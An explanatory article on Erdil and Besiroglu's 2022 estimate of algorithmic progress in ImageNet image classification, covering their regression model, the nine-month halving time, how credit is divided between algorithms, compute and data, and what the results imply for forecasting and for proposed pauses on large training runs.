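# Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision

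## What the study set out to measure, and the models it used

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is a statistical study of how computer programs became better at naming the object in a photograph. In the decade after 2012, researchers trained these programs with far more computing power and more pictures, and also found better ways to design and train them. Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how much of the improvement each of these changes accounted for. They estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given accuracy about every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months), and that algorithms and computing power contributed about equally.

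### Terms

The study examines neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting many internal parameters. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this learning takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement in training methods or model designs that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute or data.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2012, a model trained with 10^18 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^18 FLOP, because a 2012 method would have needed that much to perform as well. The *halving time* is the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. It equals the doubling time of effective compute when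 training compute is held constant.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. In these formulas, error usually falls by a roughly constant proportion each time an input doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled their equation on them.

The study measures performance on *ImageNet-1k*, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers assembled for a yearly competition. It has about 1.28 million training images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a further 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers never published the labels of the test images, so most researchers report results on the validation set. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which the model's first guess is the labelled class. *Top-5 accuracy* is the share for which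 the labelled class is among its first five guesses. The usual baseline is AlexNet, the 2012 classifier whose success in the competition brought neural networks back into favour.

### The earlier measurement

Two OpenAI researchers had already measured algorithmic progress in image classification. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the *threshold method*, measuring how much compute successive designs needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They trained 15 well-known models from scratch, including AlexNet, mostly using existing open-source code and its accompanying settings. For each model, they found the first epoch (one pass through the training images) at which it matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their AlexNet. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number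 of epochs. For one further model, EfficientNet-b0 (2019), they obtained the figures from its developers.

AlexNet trained for 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0 needed only 4 epochs at 0.39 billion to match its accuracy. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have yielded an 11-fold gain over the same period.

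The saving has two parts, since a newer model can need fewer epochs or cheaper ones. Hernandez and Brown separated them for each model that held the efficiency record for a time:

| Model | Total saving | Reduction in operations per epoch | Reduction in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 0.38 | 11 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 1.35 | 8.2 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
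| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 2.0 | 22 |

GoogLeNet took more than twice as much compute per epoch as AlexNet, and it used less in total only because it needed far fewer epochs. The ShuffleNets saved more compute by using less per epoch than by needing fewer epochs.

Some of these figures depend on choices that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the size of the training steps shrink more smoothly, which often raised a model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly changed its final accuracy.

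Because the result might depend on the level of accuracy they had picked, they repeated the exercise, in less depth, at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger network with 92.9% top-5 accuracy. The compute needed to reach that level had fallen tenfold in about four years, a halving time of 17 months, and they were surprised at how close this was to the first figure. They still thought their method understated progress, because it measures only from when a capability first appears and so leaves out any compute AlexNet itself had saved over earlier systems.

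### The objection, and the alternative

Erdil and Besiroglu considered the threshold problem unresolved. They argued that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with a modest increase in compute. When the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain nearly everything, because an old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it. They thought the choice of target could change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

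Erdil and Besiroglu also worried about scale, because some improvements help at any size while others help only in large models. They cited an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer (a more recent type of image classifier) no more compute than a network from 1989 had used, and got poor results. A small-scale test would miss the strengths of such a design. They concluded that one should look at models at the scale for which their developers built them.

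Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used a regression instead, fitting a single formula to many published results at once. The data for each model are its accuracy, its year, its training compute and the number of images in its training set. Suppose that a 2015 model and a 2020 model used the same compute and the same images, and that the later one scores higher. The regression attributes the difference to the year, and Erdil and Besiroglu interpret the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. The result does not depend on any single accuracy threshold. However, Hernandez and Brown ran an experiment and could hold conditions roughly equal, while a regression on published results has no control over how the models were trained. The effect of the year therefore also includes anything else that raised accuracy over time.

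### The 124 models

The dataset covers 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet-1k. It extends one that Thompson and colleagues compiled from published results in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to show how heavily progress in deep learning relied on growing compute.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three selection rules was to take at most three of the top models from any one paper. This keeps a paper with a dozen variants from dominating the fit. It probably also tilts the sample towards models built for high accuracy and away from the smaller versions that need less compute, which often appear in the same papers.

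Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations of earlier models, partly because they found the reported performance unreliable. In Hernandez and Brown's appendix, for example, a re-implemented AlexNet reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 83.0% in the original paper, and a re-implemented VGG-11 reached 86.8%, compared with 93.0%, though some of the gap comes from different ways of cropping the test images. Erdil and Besiroglu's other reason was that newer code runs on better software libraries, so an old design can benefit from later progress.

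They also excluded models designed through neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many candidate designs, because they expected such models to scale differently from the rest. This affects any comparison with Hernandez and Brown's earlier study, which measured a 44-fold gain ending at EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown note that EfficientNet owes much of its performance to architecture search, so the rule excludes it. Without EfficientNet, their series ends at ShuffleNet v2, with a 25-fold gain.

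The remaining sample is small and uneven. The models cluster in the later years, and more than half trained on exactly the same images, the ImageNet-1k training set. That leaves few cases for estimating the effect of additional data. When developers used more data, they usually trained first on a larger and more varied collection and then adjusted the model to ImageNet-1k, which is different from adding more images of the same kind.

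### Estimating the compute

Most of the underlying papers do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. They used two methods, both of which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains in detail. One counts operations:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × epochs × examples

In a forward pass the network processes one image and produces a guess. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters, and it takes about twice as many operations, hence the factor of 3. The other method starts from the hardware:

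training compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilization rate

Chips never sustain their data-sheet speed for a whole training run, and the utilization rate corrects for this. Where Erdil and Besiroglu could not derive the rate, they often assumed 0.3.

Counting operations usually introduces fairly modest errors. The factor of 3 is a rule of thumb, and according to Epoch AI the backward pass can take one to three times as many operations as the forward pass, depending on the layer and the number of images processed together. A more common source of error is that some authors and software tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while others count it as two, which changes the result by a factor of two. For AlexNet, putting Hernandez and Brown's 0.77 billion operations and 90 epochs into the formula, a calculation that neither paper presents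 in this form, gives about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 5.3 × 10^17 if their software counted each pair as one operation. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10^17.

The hardware method has more room for error. Epoch AI recommends a utilization rate of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks, but measured rates from 0.3 to 0.75 in its own trials with image networks on single processors. If the true rate is 0.4, an estimate made with 0.3 is a quarter too low. If it is 0.75, the true figure is two and a half times the estimate. Peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on how many digits the chip carries in each number. For hardware typical of 2020, the guide lists a speed in 16-bit arithmetic about seven times that in 32-bit arithmetic, and researchers often don't report which they used. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations wherever the details allow it, according to *Estimation*,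 the current documentation for its database of models. Even the entries it rates "confident" have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, and "likely" ones have a factor of ten.

An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same amount does not affect the result, since the regression depends only on ratios of compute. An error that drifts over time can bias it. For instance, if the estimates did not account for the move to 16-bit arithmetic around 2020, later models would seem to have used less compute than they did, and the regression would count the difference as better algorithms.

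### ImageNet as a yardstick

After the paper's release, one of its two authors called ImageNet-1k "just a bad benchmark" for evaluating vision models. They used it because they were measuring change over a decade, and the better benchmarks were too recent to have scores for the older models.

Some of the labels are wrong. The same author put the share at perhaps 1 to 2%, which now looks much too low. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had already found 2,916 errors in the validation set, about 6%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. These shares depend on where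 one draws the boundaries between classes. Kisel and colleagues point out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and that many pictures under "tiger cat" are of tigers.

Errors of this kind distort comparisons between models less than one might expect. Northcutt and colleagues found that the models' ranking stayed the same after they corrected or removed the bad labels. In Volkov and colleagues' tests, the new labels raised the scores of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points, and raised the score of the strongest model, EVA-02, by 0.05 points.

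Leaving aside the images without a valid class, EVA-02's predictions match the original labels on about 43,940 images, but at most about 42,570 of those labels can be right. The model must therefore have reproduced the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images, or a third of them. Volkov and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their figures. Some of these errors will be natural confusions between similar species, which the original annotators made as well. Others suggest that the model has learned ImageNet's labelling habits, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising images.

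A more serious doubt is whether gains on ImageNet carry over to other images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and retrained them on six practical tasks, such as recognising leaf diseases and melanomas. On four of the six, designs later than VGG, a 2014 network, brought little or no improvement. Each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of about a twentieth of a point or less on the task. The two exceptions were recognising animals in camera-trap photographs and proteins in microscope images. Earlier work had found consistent gains, but on datasets taken from the web, like ImageNet.

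More recent results mostly agree. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, compared 46 pre-trained models on nine ecological tasks and found that ImageNet accuracy explains 34% of the variation in their scores. Stevens estimates that when two models both score above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecological tasks about 30% of the time. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) reports a similar failure in systems that combine vision with language. The largest version of one network had better ImageNet accuracy than the smaller versions but was much worse at locating objects in a picture.

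However, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt, who trained six prominent methods from the ImageNet years on a different dataset, ImageNot, and saw gains from one method to the next similar to those on ImageNet. This test is arguably more relevant to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate because it trains the methods afresh on new images, whereas Stevens tested how well the features of already trained models suit a distant subject. But it covers only six methods. The algorithms of the period seem to have improved on more than ImageNet, but they may well have improved faster on ImageNet than on vision in general. Developers can fit their models ever more closely to ImageNet without using more compute or data, and the regression counts any resulting gain in accuracy as algorithmic progress.

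## The statistical model and the nine-month halving time

Erdil and Besiroglu model a classifier's accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One reflects its compute and the other its data, and both also depend on the year:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows. C is an index of compute and D is an index of data. Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet, and α₁ and β₁ alone determine its predicted accuracy. The other four coefficients set how fast each index rises with the year and with the logarithm of its input.

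The two terms multiply, so plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Even with unlimited compute, where σ(C) reaches 1, accuracy cannot exceed σ(D).

Real models deviate from any such formula, so Erdil and Besiroglu add normally distributed noise to the log odds of the accuracy P, ln(P/(1 − P)). Using log odds keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

### The link to scaling laws

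The formula resembles a scaling law for language models that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss (its prediction error), N is its number of parameters, and D here is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on. E is the loss of an ideal model, which should equal the inherent unpredictability of text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a finite amount of training on a finite sample.

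When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^−x. Putting this into the vision model and dropping the small product of the two exponentials gives

error ≈ A′/compute^α_compute + B′/images^β_data

where A′ = e^−(α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012)), and B′ has the same form with the β coefficients. Compute has taken the place of model size, because Erdil and Besiroglu found that it fitted better. A′ and B′ also shrink from year to year, whereas A and B are constants.

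The approximation is poor for early models. With the fitted coefficients it gives AlexNet an error of 58%, while the full formula gives 39%. For a 2020 model with a thousand times AlexNet's compute and the same images, the figures are 18% and 16%. (The paper does not make this comparison.)

The vision formula has no term for irreducible error like E, so it implies that a model with unlimited compute and data would reach 100% accuracy. That cannot be quite right, because some ImageNet labels are wrong. One of the two authors conceded this after the paper's release, but thought it mattered little for describing the past decade, because the best models already scored above 90%. The missing term matters more when the formula is used to extrapolate.

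### The coefficients

| Coefficient | Role | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | C for AlexNet | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | rise in C per year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | rise in C with log compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | D for AlexNet | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | rise in D per year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | rise in D with log images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

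The formula has no variable for the quality of a design or a training method, so the year coefficients capture algorithmic progress. α_year measures *compute-augmenting* progress, which has the same effect as training with more compute, and β_year measures *data-augmenting* progress, which has the same effect as training on more images. The interval for β_year includes zero, so the data do not show that data-augmenting progress occurred.

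A few cases, calculated here from the published coefficients, show how the formula behaves:

| Inputs | σ(C) | σ(D) | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute and images, 2012 | 0.709 | 0.856 | 60.7% |
| Ten times the compute, 2012 | 0.776 | 0.856 | 66.4% |
| Ten times the images, 2012 | 0.709 | 0.873 | 61.9% |
| AlexNet's compute and images, 2015 | 0.797 | 0.863 | 68.8% |

Three years of better methods thus raise AlexNet's predicted accuracy more than a tenfold increase in compute does, and a tenfold increase in images raises it very little. The paper lists the noise as −2.160, which must be the logarithm of its standard deviation, since a standard deviation cannot be negative. That makes the standard deviation about 0.115 in log odds, or 2.7 percentage points at AlexNet's level. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%, two to three points above the prediction, which is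 an ordinary miss given that much noise.

### How they fitted it

The shortage of models trained on extra images makes the data coefficients hard to estimate. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula without further constraints to resampled versions of the dataset, those coefficients took unrealistic values about 5% of the time. They therefore gave every coefficient a prior, an initial assumption that pulls the estimate towards zero unless the data support a different value. The prior for each of the four slopes has a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09). The estimates of α_year and α_compute are only about half that far from zero, so the prior probably has a mild effect on them. Erdil and Besiroglu chose the variances by cross-validation, leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the others predicted it.

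A second difficulty is that very different sets of coefficients can fit the data almost equally well, because the likelihood has several local maxima that lie far apart. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the priors solved this problem, though their appendix still describes fits that jump to another maximum in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on the version of the model. Because such jumps make ordinary standard errors unreliable, they used the bootstrap instead, drawing a new dataset at random from the old one, refitting the model, and repeating this 100 times. They call the resulting intervals 90% intervals in the text but 95% intervals in the table heading. With only 100 runs, the ends of a 95% interval depend on the two or three most extreme fits on each side.

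The formula also imposes a constant yearly rate of progress. A separate coefficient for each year would have let the rate vary, but the dataset had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate so many coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading the result as evidence that progress was steady. Nine months is an average over the decade, and a burst of progress followed by a lull could have produced the same figure.

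### From coefficients to a halving time

Doubling the compute raises C by α_compute × ln 2 = 0.154 × 0.693, or about 0.107. A year of progress raises C by 0.159, so progress takes 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months, to raise C as much as doubling the compute does.

The published figure of 8.95 months is the mean over the bootstrap runs, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The mean exceeds 8.1 at least partly because α_year is in the denominator, so an unusually slow estimate of progress raises the halving time by more than an equally unusual fast estimate lowers it. A halving time of 8.95 months corresponds to a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency per year, and the interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.4-fold to 10-fold.

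Erdil and Besiroglu write that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by the equivalent of 100.96% a year. This figure is the ratio α_year/α_compute, which is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year, not the factor of two that a reader might infer from the percentage.

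The same passage gives a 95% interval for this rate, from 24.60% to 215.18%. That converts to halving times of 3.9 to 34 months, but the reported interval is 3.55 to 25.40 months. The two should agree if they came from the same runs, because each quantity determines the other exactly. Most likely, they came from separate sets of bootstrap runs, and 100 runs are too few to estimate the ends of the interval precisely. The upper limit of about 25 months is therefore less certain than it appears.

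### Nine months or sixteen

Over seven years, a halving time of 8.95 months amounts to a 670-fold saving in compute, compared with the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured, which corresponds to a halving time of 16 months. The interval, however, runs from 10-fold to 13 million-fold over the same period. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) therefore call the two results consistent in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary for Epoch AI's website. In the paper, they still offer two reasons why their estimated rate is faster.

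The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and easy targets make progress look slow. In support they list halving times for five levels of accuracy, ranging from 7.72 months down to 0.67. The list looks like evidence about the threshold method, but four of the five figures can be reproduced almost exactly from the fitted coefficients, with the images held at ImageNet-1k and the year set to 2017:

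| Top-1 accuracy | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach in 2017 |

So the figures appear to be outputs of the regression, not results from repeating Hernandez and Brown's experiment with a harder target.

The recalculation also shows that the spread in halving times comes from β_year. If β_year were zero, every attainable level would have the same halving time, 8.1 months. Because β_year is slightly positive, the ceiling that the data term sets on accuracy rises slowly, from 85.6% in 2012 to 88.0% in 2023 for a model trained on ImageNet-1k. Just below the ceiling, a model needs an enormous amount of compute, and a tiny rise in the ceiling removes most of that need. The ceiling does not reach the 88% level until about 2023, and one would expect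 a halving time of 0.67 months just after it does. The claim that the choice of target can change the rate tenfold depends on this one row and on β_year, which Erdil and Besiroglu could not distinguish from zero. From 60% to 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4.

Erdil and Besiroglu mention 2021 models that reached about 87% without extra images, within a percentage point of the formula's ceiling for that year. They caution in their summary that their plots of compute requirements may extrapolate the model beyond the range where it is valid, and the same may be true of the 88% row.

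None of this can explain a gap between nine months and sixteen. The regression gives a halving time of 7.7 months at AlexNet's level, and no easier target would bring it above 8.1. Hernandez and Brown's second measurement, 17 months at the harder ResNet-50 level, supports the same conclusion. The choice of target can still matter a lot in practice. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article on software progress in language models, mentions a threshold estimate of 30,000-fold a year, but attributes it to having only a handful of models to fit the line to.

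Erdil and Besiroglu's second reason is that Hernandez and Brown ran AlexNet with modern libraries such as cuDNN, which carry out the standard operations of a neural network on graphics chips. These faster libraries may have made AlexNet look more efficient than it was. But Hernandez and Brown measured compute in operations, and a faster library does the same number of operations in less time. They also state that their figure leaves out gains from better use of the chips.

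Faster software cannot explain the measured progress for most models in the regression. It could affect the data only where Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from training time, assuming a fixed utilization rate, because a faster run would then appear to have used less compute.

Other features of the 2020 experiment seem more likely to have lowered the rate of progress it measured. Hernandez and Brown believed that their AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, which reduces the number of operations it needs. They also trained most of the models with nearly the same settings and little tuning, so improvements in training methods, as opposed to designs, would hardly show in their result, whereas the regression uses each model as its developers trained it. It is unknown how much of the gap this explains, and the interval of 4 to 25 months is so wide that there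 may be no real gap.

### Use in forecasting

Epoch AI uses the estimate in its Direct Approach model, which forecasts when AI might transform the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The model projects how much compute developers will be able to buy, multiplies it by the gain from better algorithms, and compares the result with an estimate of the effective compute that such AI would need. Its rate of algorithmic progress comes from Erdil and Besiroglu and is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the same 2.5-fold gain, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Before July 2023 the rate came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.75. The appendix still lists a distribution that matches the poll, centred on 0.55.

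The model multiplies the vision rate by a "domain transfer" factor, which again comes from a staff poll. The factor's median in the appendix is about 0.66, which gives a halving time of roughly 14 months when the vision rate is 0.4. Another parameter caps the total gain. Without these adjustments, the two ends of the 80% interval would differ by a factor of about 200,000 after ten years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities shows how heavily such estimates can depend on the halving time. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and deliberately assumed slower progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but later data suggested 200%, and this was the main reason her forecast date, in the 2050s, now looks far too late. The essay explains the error by citing research that found the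 apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. If that research is Erdil and Besiroglu's list of thresholds, it supports the explanation only weakly, although frontier AI may well have progressed faster for other reasons.

One of the paper's two authors advised against using point estimates of around a doubling a year to forecast timelines. The author expected progress towards general AI to be slower than on ImageNet, where researchers can test ideas directly on the benchmark and see at once whether they help. Later estimates for language models have mostly been faster. Epoch AI's newsletter lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and its writer's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

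## How the credit was divided between algorithms, compute and data

The halving time measures how fast algorithms improved, but developers were also adding compute and images in the same years, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that share with their fitted formula, which predicts a model's accuracy from its year, its training compute and its number of training images.

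### Why the order matters

In this formula, accuracy rises along a curve that flattens towards the top, so the same improvement adds more to a weak model than to a strong one. The input that changes first is measured on the steep part of the curve and therefore looks more important. If accuracy were a simple sum of three terms, each input would contribute the same amount whatever the order.

Take AlexNet and an imaginary 2020 model that used the same images and a hundred times the compute. The published coefficients give the predicted accuracy of both, and of the two mixed cases in between (the example is not in the paper):

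| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| 2020 methods | 78.4% | 82.7% |

The total gain is 22.0 percentage points. How it is divided depends on whether algorithms or compute change first, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either order. If algorithms change first, they account for 17.7 points (80%) and the extra compute for 4.3. If compute changes first, it accounts for 10.5 points and algorithms for 11.5 (52%).

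The *Shapley value* of an input is its contribution averaged over every possible order in which the inputs can change. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. In the example, methods account for (17.7 + 11.5)/2 = 14.6 points, or about two thirds of the gain, and compute accounts for (4.3 + 10.5)/2 = 7.4 points, or about one third. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all six possible orders of their three inputs, which were year, compute and data. The shares always add up to the whole gain, and two inputs with the same effect always get the same share.

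The method uses a formula to estimate accuracies for models that hardly anyone built, such as one with 2020 methods and a 2012 budget. One of the two authors later cautioned against using the formula for models with an unusual combination of data, compute and algorithmic efficiency. The author added that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. If so, the 78.4% in the table is too high, and algorithms get too much credit. The author also saw a bias in the other direction, because few researchers try to make new methods work on small budgets, which makes compute look more necessary than it is.

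### The shares

Erdil and Besiroglu compared eleven pairs of well-known models and divided the credit for the improvement in each pair among algorithms, compute and data. The models include ResNeXt-101, a refinement of ResNet; BiT-L, a large network pre-trained on many more images; and ViT-H/14, a large Vision Transformer.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 64.9% | 35.1% | none added |
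| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 (2016) | 70.6% | 29.3% | none added |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L (2019) | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25% to 70% of progress to algorithms in most cases and 30% to 55% to compute, although the highest compute share they list is 49.8%. Data accounts for 12% to 28% where developers added images. They conclude from these figures that algorithms were "roughly as important" as compute.

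Their summary for Epoch AI gives rounder numbers: about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. No row of the paper has exactly this split. It comes closest to the three comparisons between AlexNet and the newest models, which average 42% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 13% for data. The average over all eleven pairs is 41%, 43% and 17%. (Neither average is in the paper, and the pairs overlap, so they are not eleven independent results.)

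Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the split changed over time, which the averages don't show. Algorithms get the largest share of the credit only in the two pairs that end by 2016, and compute gets the largest share in the other nine. The split changed because developers increased compute faster and because the extra images used to train the later models took some of the credit. It does not show that algorithmic progress slowed down, because the formula holds the yearly rate of that progress constant.

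Compute and compute-augmenting progress receive equal credit when they raise the compute index C by the same amount. At the published rate of progress, that happens when training compute grows about 2.7-fold a year. If developers increase compute faster than that, the credit shifts to compute even if methods improve as quickly as before, so an equal split depends partly on developers' budgets.

The division of credit is uncertain, and the shares are reported without intervals. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, compute-augmenting progress accounts for 38.3% of the credit and compute for 44.4%. If the yearly rate of progress were at the lower end of its 95% interval and nothing else changed, the share for algorithms would be about a fifth of the share for compute. At the upper end, it would be about one and a half times as large. This is a rough calculation from the published coefficients, but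 it shows how far the true split could be from "roughly as important".

Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether the result depends on measuring accuracy in percentage points. Going from 90% to 95% is arguably a bigger achievement than going from 60% to 65%, and log odds reflect this by stretching the scale near 100%. Using log odds changed the algorithms' share by at most 1.4 points in any pair. The choice of unit therefore hardly affects the result, but the check uses the same formula and coefficients, so it doesn't test them.

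The tables contain a few slips. Two rows of the log-odds version add up to 98.6% and 103.1%, too far from 100% to be explained by rounding. The main table lists ResNet-50's improvement on AlexNet as 23.7 points, but its other figures imply 13.8, since BiT-L beats AlexNet by 24.2 points and ResNet-50 by 10.4. The shares should be unaffected, since they come from predicted accuracies.

As further support, Erdil and Besiroglu cite similar results for other kinds of software. In some of these fields, researchers could test directly how old programs ran on new machines and new programs on old ones. For linear programming, a type of optimisation problem, hardware became about 20 times faster over two decades and algorithms about 9 times. For the harder version in which some variables must be whole numbers, algorithms became about 50 times faster. In computer chess, hardware contributed roughly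 twice as much as software.

Later work on AI has not settled on one ratio. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) attributes 56% of the time that newer language models save on professional tasks to compute and 44% to algorithms, treating everything compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used Shapley values, as the vision study did, and gave compute scaling 60% to 95% of the credit.

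### Better use of compute, or of data?

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes two kinds of algorithmic progress: compute-augmenting, which makes better use of compute, and data-augmenting, which makes better use of data. They used Shapley values again to divide the credit between the two. Algorithms accounted for 64.9% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, with 59.7 percentage points from better use of compute and 5.2 from better use of data. Across all the model pairs, compute-augmenting progress explained between 4 and 11 times as much as data-augmenting progress.

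The evidence for this split is weaker than the ratios suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that data-augmenting progress expands the effective amount of data by 37.64% a year, with a 95% interval from −46.95% to 134.46%. Like the corresponding rate for compute, these are yearly changes in a natural logarithm. The central estimate is equivalent to a 1.5-fold gain a year, and the interval runs from a loss of more than a third to a 3.8-fold gain. The interval includes zero, but its upper end is above the central estimate for compute, 100.96%.

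Much of this uncertainty comes from the many models that trained on the same ImageNet-1k images. For those models, the data term changes only with the year, which also changes the compute term. The regression can separate the two effects only through the shape of the curve, because compute-augmenting progress helps most when a model is short of compute and data-augmenting progress helps most when it is short of data. Separating them reliably would require early and late models that are short of compute, as well as early and late models that are short of data.

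The low credit for data-augmenting progress also follows from the small coefficient on images. If the regression underestimates the value of extra images, it may underestimate the value of using them better.

Erdil and Besiroglu noticed that the advantage of compute-augmenting progress shrank over time, from 11-fold between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to roughly 7-fold between AlexNet and ViT-e, an even larger Vision Transformer. They suggest that growing budgets reduced the need for ideas that save compute. The formula would produce such a decline anyway, because further gains on the compute side add less as σ(C) approaches 1.

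The formula counts images without regard to how useful they are, so this division of credit does not account for data quality. Quality can matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured a 12-fold efficiency gain in small language models from better text collections and a 3.7-fold gain from better models and training methods.

### Would a halt to larger training runs stop progress?

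Proposals for a pause in AI development almost always aim to stop very large training runs. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that this would end the growth of training compute but hardly slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods through many small runs. By this reasoning, even an indefinite halt to runs above the current size would only about double the time until advanced AI arrives, delaying it by years at most rather than decades.

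If algorithms supply half of the progress and continue at full speed, the same progress takes twice as long. For the later vision models, where algorithms' share is about a quarter to a third, the same arithmetic gives three to four times as long. The commenter expected less than a doubling, arguing that algorithms matter much more for hard tasks. But in the paper that claim depends largely on the estimated halving time at 88% accuracy, which is the least reliable of the five estimates.

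Another commenter replied that the decomposition can help with forecasting but is not a causal model. It cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers use compute to find algorithms. The regression includes only the compute used to train each model, not the compute used in the experiments and failed attempts that led to its design, so the results of that work appear as algorithmic progress. The commenter therefore expected algorithmic progress to stall once compute did. As an example, the commenter said that networks with shortcut connections, the central idea of ResNet, already existed in 1989, when nobody had enough compute to benefit from them.

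The first commenter objected that this answered a different claim. A halt to larger runs would leave researchers free to experiment, and compute would keep getting cheaper. In practice, the commenter argued, researchers test an idea in small runs and extrapolate, so they know quite well how it will perform before they use it in a large one. Another, more cautious reply said that some techniques seem to work much better above a certain size, and that someone has to confirm that an improvement holds up at full scale.

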